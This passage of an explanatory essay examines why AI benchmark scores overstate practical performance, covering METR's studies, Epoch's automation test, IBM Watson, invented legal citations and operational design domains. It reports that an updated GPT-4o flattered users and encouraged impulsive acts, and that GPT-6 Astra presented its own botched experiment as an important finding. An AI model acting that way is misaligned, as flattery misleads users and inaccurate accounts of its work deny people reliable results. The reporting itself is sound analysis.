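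Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. It succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%) and passed 20 of the tasks at least once. If each task was run three times, the task it never passed accounts for three of the five failures, so it passed 18 or 19 tasks (86% or 90%) every time. If failures were independent, it would have passed about 78% of the tasks every time. Fable 5.1 therefore seems closer to the agent that fails on the same tasks each time, although five failures are too few to be sure.

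Neither result covers rewording, confidence or safety, and both come from tasks with a clear measure of success. GPT-6 Astra's win rate of 17% at the hardest difficulty shows that an agent can be reliable on easy cases and very unreliable on harder ones of the same kind.

### Code that passes its tests

A fix helps a software project only if the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, are willing to use it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares maintainers' decisions with the automatic score on SWE-bench Verified. (A PR, or "pull request", is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written a fix.

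Maintainers can be inconsistent too. When METR gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before, they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% approval rate would get 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score, compared with about 35 points before it. Even then, roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been good enough to accept.

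Some of the rejected fixes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or did not solve the problem, even though they passed every test. The mix of problems changed between models. Claude Opus 4 solved only a few more tasks to the maintainers' satisfaction than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were now fixes that worked but were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality.

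Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that is equally good. METR checked for this by showing the maintainers some fixes for 27 tasks that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one task. On this benchmark, then, the tests were much more often too lenient than too strict.

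METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments from the maintainers and revise the fix. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review more generous to the AI.

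It is less clear whether the gap was growing. The approval rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but this difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best when released. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be quite different for models from late 2026. METR suggests that its findings make the slowdown in its earlier trial of experienced programmers slightly less surprising.

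### Medical advice to the public

The gap can be larger when the person using the model cannot judge its answers. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a family doctor. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked, such as a search engine. Bean, Payne and colleagues also gave the same situations directly to the models.

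| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group at identifying conditions or deciding what to do. A hospital that expected its patients to do as well as the model itself would have overestimated them by at least 60 percentage points on identifying conditions and at least 12 on deciding what to do.

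The main obstacle was how participants used the models, not what the models knew. Participants often left out important details, as real patients do, and did not always adopt the model's correct suggestions. Neither problem could arise in the direct test, which gave the model the full description at once and took its answer as final. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, played by another language model, but the simulations did not predict how well people would do.

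The models alone chose the right course of action only a little more than half the time, so even perfect communication would have left many people with bad advice. All three models date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, which would narrow the gap. Exam scores can't measure this ability because exam questions already contain the details.

### Freelance and office work

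Benchmarks of paid work are meant to measure performance closer to what happens in practice. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on projects from 358 Upwork freelancers, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the benchmark was introduced, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard.

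According to the Center for AI Safety, Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, a more than sixfold increase in under a year. Some of the increase is due to a better set-up rather than better models. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each project, whereas Fable 5 could spend $150 and worked with a second agent that criticised its drafts. This is still a reasonable way to find out what AI can now do for a client. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which had similar help and up to $50 per project, reached 8.3% and 6.3%.

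The projects exclude work that involves talking to the client. In practice, a freelancer can ask what the client wants, and a client can ask for changes. The index may therefore underestimate what an agent could achieve with some guidance, and it does not measure how well an agent would deal with a client.

Epoch ran a similar test, giving six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got one attempt, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But if an employee had submitted any of the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

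The 35% of requirements the models did not meet can matter more than the 65% they met. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and capped their output length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee who did not notice the mistake might publish a false result, and one who checked everything would save less time than one would expect from the score.

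Hong and colleagues had also dropped the task of making a basic chart from the test, because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task. A benchmark that drops tasks once AI can do them will always make AI seem unable to do the job. The result is good evidence that models could not yet do the remaining tasks, but it understates how much of Epoch's work they can do.

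In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models, including the two at the top of Epoch's general index, and none met the standard for employees either.

| Benchmark | Best model listed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% of projects acceptable |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% of tasks passed |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.8% of attempts passed |
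| Epoch's own work (October 2026) | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 65% of requirements met, but no work acceptable as it was |

The tax figures come from Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which has 50 professional tax assignments. An attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the requirements. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, so it has some interest in tests that reveal weaknesses. Still, a strict standard makes sense for a tax return because one wrong figure can cost the client money.

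The benchmarks cover different work and set different standards, so their results can range from 10.8% to 65% without contradiction. For the same reason, an employer can't use any of them to determine what share of "office work" AI can do.

### Can benchmarks be repaired?

Benchmarks have shaped the field of AI. As Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts, poor results on a speech recognition benchmark in 1987 helped drive funding away from AI research. In 2012, a neural network's success on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, revived interest. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks they are broken but fixable.

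In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt argues that benchmarks are more trustworthy for ranking models than for measuring how well each one performs. An experiment in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) supports this. Recht and colleagues collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed.

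Rankings can go wrong if some developers have trained their models on the kind of question in the benchmark and others have not. Unlike models trained on leaked answers, these models have seen only similar questions. Hardt, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner proposed giving every model the same practice before the test. When they did this, newer models lost much of their advantage over older ones trained with similar computing power. Outside researchers can use this remedy only on models they can train further.

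Other ways to fix benchmarks are simpler. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch has begun to review them. In one round, it verified one benchmark, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge another four. OpenAI notes that flaws have become easier to find as models have improved. Rabanser and colleagues want benchmarks that repeat each task and vary its details automatically, which would also make it harder for agents to look up answers online.

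Some critics doubt that better maintenance is enough. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that no fixed set of tasks can stand for general ability, because someone has to choose the tasks and that choice reflects a particular purpose. Even a benchmark with no marking errors or leaks would lack construct validity if people treated its score as a measure of general intelligence. The objection is weaker against a benchmark meant to cover only one kind of work, such as preparing tax returns.

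Hardt and his critics are partly answering different questions. A good ranking helps a company that has already decided to buy a model choose the best one, but it doesn't show how often the model will do a task acceptably, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to hand the task over. Rankings are also a safe guide only for work similar to what was tested. GPT-6 Astra was near the top of Epoch's general index, but it passed 4.8% of attempts at the tax assignments, less than half as many as Claude Sonnet 5.5. Epoch automated part of its chart-making only after testing the models on its own charts and judging them by the standard it applies to its staff.

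## How sellers and users come to expect too much

Epoch could try the models on its own charts before relying on them. People who cannot do this form their expectations from experts' forecasts, sellers' claims and their own impressions, all of which can be badly wrong.

### Promises about AI since the 1960s

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Both men knew the technology as well as anyone. They had watched early programs prove theorems and solve puzzles, and they expected progress to continue.

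In a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He attributed part of the disappointment to what he called the combinatorial explosion. If a program plans by trying every sequence of actions, with ten options at each step, a five-step problem has 100,000 sequences and a fifteen-step problem has 10¹⁵. A program that solves the short problem in one second would need about 300 years for the long one. Success on small problems was therefore weak evidence about large ones, an early case of Doyle's Catch.

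British funding for AI research shrank after the report. But Lighthill's argument applied mainly to programs that search blindly, and later programs learned which options to try first. He was better at explaining why the promises had failed than at predicting what AI could eventually do.

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in November 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and meant only the analysis of images.

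His remark made a claim about a machine and a claim about a job. Models have since matched radiologists on some narrow image-reading tasks, but the claim about the job also depends on the substitution assumption. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and faster reading may lead doctors to order more scans. Growing employment of radiologists is therefore poor evidence that the models read images badly.

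### IBM Watson at M. D. Anderson

IBM's Watson computer became famous in 2011 by beating two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. IBM then looked for a business use, and its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, called the company's impact on health care "our moon shot" (Advisory Board, 2021).

In 2012, the MD Anderson Cancer Center, a University of Texas hospital in Houston, approved a small investment in a project led by Lynda Chin. Chin described the project's ultimate goal as raising the standard of cancer care worldwide, according to The Medical Republic's *When it comes to medical care, the dreams of artificial intelligence*. The following year, MD Anderson (2013) announced that it was using Watson in its "mission to eradicate cancer". The tool, called the Oncology Expert Advisor, was supposed to suggest treatments and match patients with clinical trials.

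*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) reports that MD Anderson spent $62 million over five years on its IBM Watson project. Of that, $39 million went to IBM and $23 million to the consultancy PwC, according to *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*. The hospital spent almost all of the money without the approval of the university's board, according to CIO. By September 2016, when IBM ended its support, doctors were not using the Watson tool to treat patients and no other hospital had tried it.

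Accounts differ about what the tool learned from. Raji and Dobbe write that privacy laws prevented Watson from using patients' records, so it relied on official guidelines and medical journals. But in its announcement, the hospital had promised insights from its patient databases. A university audit, quoted in ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017), likewise says the purpose was to apply Watson to the existing records of patients with leukaemia and lung cancer. Both accounts may be partly right, because a tool could take its advice from guidelines and read a patient's record only to decide which advice applied.

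Some of the confusion may come from Watson for Oncology, a separate product that IBM developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. Its recommendations came entirely from people who told it how to treat patients with particular characteristics, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Its marketing suggested that it found treatments in masses of data. The product could still have been useful for spreading one hospital's expertise, but that is much less than the marketing suggested. IBM's executives said that the product was in its infancy, was improving quickly and already saved doctors time.

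At M. D. Anderson, the obstacles were largely practical. Engadget (2017) reported that the project switched from leukaemia to lung cancer, and that the hospital then changed its medical records software, which Watson could not work with without an overhaul. According to OncLive, doctors would have had to rely on outdated information about drugs and clinical trials.

Raji and Dobbe add that doctors lacked confidence in the tool because its advice was too general and slow to adapt. They give the example of a cancer drug that regulators approved in 2018 after results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. Systems that need many examples do have this weakness, but an approval in 2018 cannot explain why a hospital stopped using the tool in 2016.

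The audit examined how the hospital had managed and paid for the project, not the tool's scientific merit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*. IBM called the pilot a success and cited the audit's figure of 90% accuracy in supporting lung cancer treatment decisions. That figure is consistent with the outcome, because even a tool that gives good advice is useless on a ward if it cannot read the current records.

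Another product, Watson for Genomics, did better. It searched the literature for treatments and trials that matched the genetic changes in a patient's tumour. Raji and Dobbe attribute its success to the consistent, structured form in which laboratories record genetic information. *How Watson Can Help Pinpoint Therapies for Cancer Patients*, published by Chief Healthcare Executive, describes a study of 1,018 patients. A panel of experts had found a genetic change that doctors could act on in 703 cases, and Watson confirmed these. It also found more options for 323 patients. Many of these options were newly opened clinical trials that the panel could not have known about.

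Becker's Hospital Review notes that IBM took part in the study, and finding a treatment option does not necessarily help a patient live longer. Even this product had a difficult start. Advisory Board reports that cancer specialists at the University of North Carolina, IBM's partner, had seen Watson on *Jeopardy!* and "assumed it was an answer machine". Each quiz question has one correct answer, which the quizmaster knows, but doctors choosing a cancer treatment often have no single correct answer and nobody who can tell them which choice is right.

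### False claims and misleading ones

Rometty's "moon shot" was too vague to disprove, but regulators can more easily challenge a claim that includes a number. In April 2025 the FTC, which had already brought the case against Evolv, accused Workado of advertising that its software could distinguish AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy. Independent tests on general text had found 53% accuracy, hardly better than a coin toss if half the texts are AI-written. According to the FTC, the model worked effectively only on academic writing, so customers who used it on other kinds of text faced a distribution shift.

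The FTC also acted against DoNotPay, which sold "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the product's work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. A seller who has not tested a product has no basis for a claim about its performance, even if the claim turns out to be true, so the case did not require proof that the product was bad.

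Sellers sometimes advertise what they only hope to build. *AI @ Work*, by Neff, McGrath and Prakash, describes Engineer.ai, an Indian start-up that advertised AI that would help customers build 80% of an app in about an hour, when human engineers did the work. The company's leaders hoped the publicity would attract investors, whose money would pay to develop the AI. Customers may get a good app this way without learning what AI can do.

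Even an accurate performance figure can lead users to expect too much. Neff and colleagues also describe a Google system that screened patients in Thailand for an eye disease caused by diabetes. It was right 90% of the time in the laboratory, but its developers had trained it on high-quality images and set it to reject poor ones. Nurses in the clinics worked quickly and in bad light, so the system rejected many of their pictures. A clinic that expected correct results for nine in ten patients would have failed to account for those whose pictures were rejected.

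### Why fluent answers seem competent

Users can also mislead themselves by taking fluent writing as a sign of knowledge. Fluency, like a high exam score, is weaker evidence of competence in a language model than in a person, because a model writes fluently even about subjects it often gets wrong.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 that people who read language models' answers with their usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged the model's accuracy better when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own uncertainty. Part of the error therefore came from how the models wrote, which developers can change.

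### Why saved effort can feel like saved time

People who have used a tool for weeks may still judge it no better than people who have only read its answers. The best-known evidence is METR's trial of 16 experienced programmers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards.

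The programmers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI on each task, so programmers could not keep the easy tasks for the AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The table converts the results into minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

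| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' belief after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured figure runs from 102 to 139 minutes, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. It is clearer that the programmers misjudged the tools' effect, since after weeks of use they still believed the tools had saved them 20% of their time.

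The programmers were fairly good at estimating time in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But to judge how much time a tool saves, a programmer also has to know how long the same task would have taken without it, which nobody observes. If a programmer spends 119 minutes on a task and believes that AI saved 20%, they are assuming it would have taken 149 minutes without AI. In the trial, such tasks took about 100 minutes without AI.

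Easier work may help to explain the mistake. In screen recordings, programmers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. Some said this took less effort, and time can seem to pass faster when work is less demanding. But Becker and colleagues found the evidence on trading speed for ease unclear, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

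The researchers found better evidence for five other causes of the slowdown. The programmers knew their projects so well that they needed little help, while the AI performed poorly on large projects and lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. It was also unreliable, and programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The fifth cause was the programmers' optimism about AI. Using it was optional even on tasks that allowed it, so programmers with accurate expectations could have avoided it when it didn't help.

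### What METR's revision changed

METR's first trial is no longer good evidence that AI slows programmers down. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial (95% confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more).

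METR considers even these figures unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some programmers found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. The missing programmers and tasks were probably the ones AI helped most, so METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than it measured.

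Later evidence also suggests that AI speeds up work, but it doesn't measure the gain for an ordinary programmer. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 sped up a program as much in about 4.4 hours as people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 did in eight. That is a 1.8-fold gain over an older model, with no comparison to working without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a whole company. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check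 the estimate.

The finding about misjudgement has held up better. METR (2025) already considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much sturdier lesson than "AI slows down developers". In a METR survey published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, 1.4-fold to 2-fold, so they did not assume that everything they did faster was worth doing. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

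### Claimed and implied gains in companies

Managers have to judge the effect of AI on hundreds of people's work at once. *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 2026) describes a survey of more than 700 executives, mostly chief financial officers, conducted around the end of 2025. On average, they reported that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% that year.

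The survey also asked how much AI had changed their companies' revenue and employment. Baslandze and colleagues used these answers to calculate a second figure:

implied productivity gain = % change in revenue due to AI − % change in employment due to AI

If AI raised a company's revenue by 0.5% and reduced its staff by 0.1%, the implied gain would be 0.6%. The average implied gain for 2025 was also 0.6% in the revised paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. The executives claimed about three times the gain that their other answers implied.

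Both figures come from the same executives' opinions, so the comparison shows that their answers are inconsistent but doesn't check them against company accounts. The questions also used coarse ranges, so an executive who chose "1 to 5%" was counted as reporting 3%, but Baslandze and colleagues got similar results when they converted the ranges in other ways.

They think the difference probably reflects delay, since a company may work better for some time before it earns more. Executives' forecasts for 2026 implied a gain of 1.8%, the same as the gain they had claimed for 2025, which fits this explanation. But overly optimistic forecasts would produce the same pattern. Some of the saved time may also never show up in the accounts, for example if an analyst who finishes a report in half the time uses the rest of the day to write another that nobody needs.

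### Forecasts that were too low

Experts have recently expected too little of AI as well. In November 2024 Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best models could then solve fewer than 2% of them, and Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, thought the problems would remain too hard for AI for at least several years. By December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could solve about 40% of them.

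Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did it in April 2025, before the institute had published the forecasts.

### Biased or only poorly informed?

Buyers can expect too much of an AI product even when nobody has lied or been unduly hopeful. Poorly informed buyers may overestimate products about as often as they underestimate them, but they are more likely to choose the ones they overestimate. Suppose ten products would each save a company 10% of its time, and the company's estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten estimates will average about 17.7%. A company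 that buys the product with the highest estimate will therefore expect, on average, to save about 17.7% of its time but will save only 10%.

The decision theorists James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. Better information reduces it. If the company tested the products well enough to cut the standard deviation to 1 point, the highest estimate would average about 11.5%. Sellers' exaggerations and users' misplaced trust in fluent answers raise expectations further.

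The recent errors also differ in what people were trying to predict. Hinton, METR's programmers and probably the finance chiefs expected too much from AI in real work, while Tao and the biosecurity experts expected too little from it on a test. This pattern is consistent with the gap between test scores and practical performance, because someone can underestimate how quickly models will improve and still overestimate how much an organisation will gain from them. However, a handful of well-known cases cannot establish how common either error is. There are also exceptions, such as the programmers who wrote a small web server with GitHub Copilot and underestimated how much time it had saved them.

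Low estimates from METR's staff suggest that people can learn to expect less from AI, but ordinary experience may not teach them to. In METR's first trial, the programmers' estimate of AI's effect on their speed barely changed after they used the tools. A company that wants a better estimate has to time similar work with and without AI, and METR's second trial suggests doing this before staff refuse to work without AI.

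## Uses that nobody evaluated

A company can measure how long a task takes with and without AI only if it has thought to use AI for that task. Similarly, developers can test a model only on the uses they have in mind. People then find other uses, and often expect the model to do as well there as it did in the tests.

A use can go unevaluated in several ways. The seller may state no particular purpose, as when a developer offers a chatbot for almost anything. Users may find their own uses for a system, or other companies may build products on a model without its developer's knowledge. A tested use can also spread to new people and places, which may cause a distribution shift.

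An unevaluated use may work perfectly well. Until someone measures it, though, nobody knows how large the performance gap is.

### Invented court citations

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury. In March 2023, his lawyers filed a document in a New York federal court that cited several decisions no court had made. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had got them from ChatGPT. ChatGPT had hallucinated them, meaning it had invented them and presented them as fact.

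Schwartz had always worked in state courts, and his firm's legal database gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT and assumed that it was "like a super search engine", according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. A search engine may return the wrong document but doesn't normally invent one, so Schwartz was not looking for the most serious fault, which was that ChatGPT could make up cases.

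Schwartz had a chance to notice the problem. Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) records that he searched for the full text of one decision, *Varghese*, could not find it, and assumed it was unpublished or hard to get. Avianca's lawyers then listed seven decisions that they could not find either. When the court demanded copies, Schwartz's firm supplied extracts. In the extract from *Varghese*, a claim over a death turned into a claim by a man who had missed an overbooked flight.

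Trusting ChatGPT despite this evidence looks like automation bias. But that bias can't explain everything the lawyers did, because Castel also found that they had acted in bad faith and made false statements to the court. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he objected that the lawyers had not checked ChatGPT's output and had stood by the cases after the court questioned them.

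Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of such cases. It contained 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, as *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports.

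The number of new cases has begun to fall. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth quarter so far. He mostly credits better models and tools, and he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts. The number fell even though use of AI seems to have grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

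Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, about 944 of its cases date from before 2026. The database held only 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so he has added more than 200 of those 944 since then. The database also leaves out hallucinations that nobody noticed. With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, as he explains in *AI Hallucination Cases*. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, so the count can't be turned into a failure rate.

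Companies also sell AI tools specifically for legal research, which look up real documents before answering. Varun Magesh and colleagues found in a 2025 article, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), that these tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Stating a purpose does not make a product accurate, but it did give the researchers a definite use to test, and a law firm that knows the failure rate can plan its checking accordingly.

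Newer errors can be harder to find. Hicks describes research in which even the best models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up, or relied on decisions a court had since set aside. Free software can check whether a case exists, but someone still has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument. If models invent fewer cases but keep misusing real ones, Charlotin's count could fall faster than the harm does.

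### An overly agreeable ChatGPT

OpenAI has also had to catch up with what people use ChatGPT for. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. For this update, it added scores based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

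The update generally did well on OpenAI's fixed tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But OpenAI measured their approval partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also just added to the training, so this approval was weak evidence that the model was not too agreeable. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers and released it.

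The company could see the problem by Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI wrote afterwards that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less often a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a use adopted by one in a thousand of them would have involved half a million people.

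Personal advice had been partly evaluated. OpenAI had tested the model's answers to questions about suicide and health, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, though not yet as part of the release process. The company needed a test for flattery anyway, because flattery is a fault in ordinary uses too. The new use mainly increased the harm that flattery could do. A student loses little if a chatbot praises a bad essay, but someone who quits a job in anger because a chatbot encouraged them may regret it for years.

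OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to hold back updates over problems with a model's behaviour even when the metrics are good.

### The operational design domain

Engineers who build automated vehicles can record the conditions under which a system is designed to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). A carmaker might state, for example, that its system drives only on motorways, by day and in clear weather. Good results under those conditions don't show that the car can handle a city street in snow.

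Stating the conditions a system is meant for lets drivers, investigators and regulators see which uses the evidence covers, but it does not stop people from using the system elsewhere. Drivers have used Tesla's Autopilot outside its recommended conditions.

An aircraft's flight envelope similarly specifies the combinations of altitude and speed at which the aircraft should function. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) works through the example of a hypothetical component that uses machine learning during take-off. It gives speed as a Mach number, the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound.

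| | Speed (Mach) | Altitude (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| Domain written for the component | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 |
| Domain of the learned model inside it | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 |
| Conditions in use, if cargo aircraft have it too | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 |

The model covers fewer kinds of take-off than the component because the engineers have too little data to train it on take-offs below sea level. Because they know about this limit, they can make the surrounding software detect these take-offs and handle them another way. Cargo aircraft are a greater concern. They are often heavy enough to exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, and if the engineers forgot about them when defining the domain, they would discover the mistake only in operation.

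Such omissions are hard to avoid. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) points out that conditions also affect one another. An aircraft's landing speed, for instance, depends on the weather and visibility, and engineers can hardly define every such relationship in advance. The paper therefore proposes calculating the domain from recorded data. This method needs conditions that engineers can express as numbers, such as speed or rainfall, and it is much less clear how to express everything people type into a chatbot that way.

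### Khlaaf's argument about general-purpose models

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security company Trail of Bits, applied the idea to AI in general in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Khlaaf argued that general-purpose models have no defined operating conditions, which makes evaluating their risk and safety intractable.

A risk assessment starts with hazards, which are states of a system that can lead to harm under particular conditions. For each hazard, an engineer estimates how likely it is and how severe the harm would be. Both estimates depend on how the system is used. A wrong number is harmless in a bedtime story but can kill someone in an insulin prescription. If the developer hasn't said what the model is for, the assessor has to consider far more possible uses than anyone could assess.

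Khlaaf proposes assessing each intended use separately. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving "generic" vehicles of every kind. Similarly, an assessor of an AI system would describe the field it is for, the people involved, how data enter and leave, the groups who might suffer discrimination and the assets at risk. The same model could then pass for one use and fail for another.

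This should work well when an organisation chooses the use, such as a bank that installs a model to answer customers' letters. It helps less with a chatbot that people can use for anything. Schwartz decided on his own to use ChatGPT as a legal search engine, and nobody was going to assess the risks first.

### What 300 successes show

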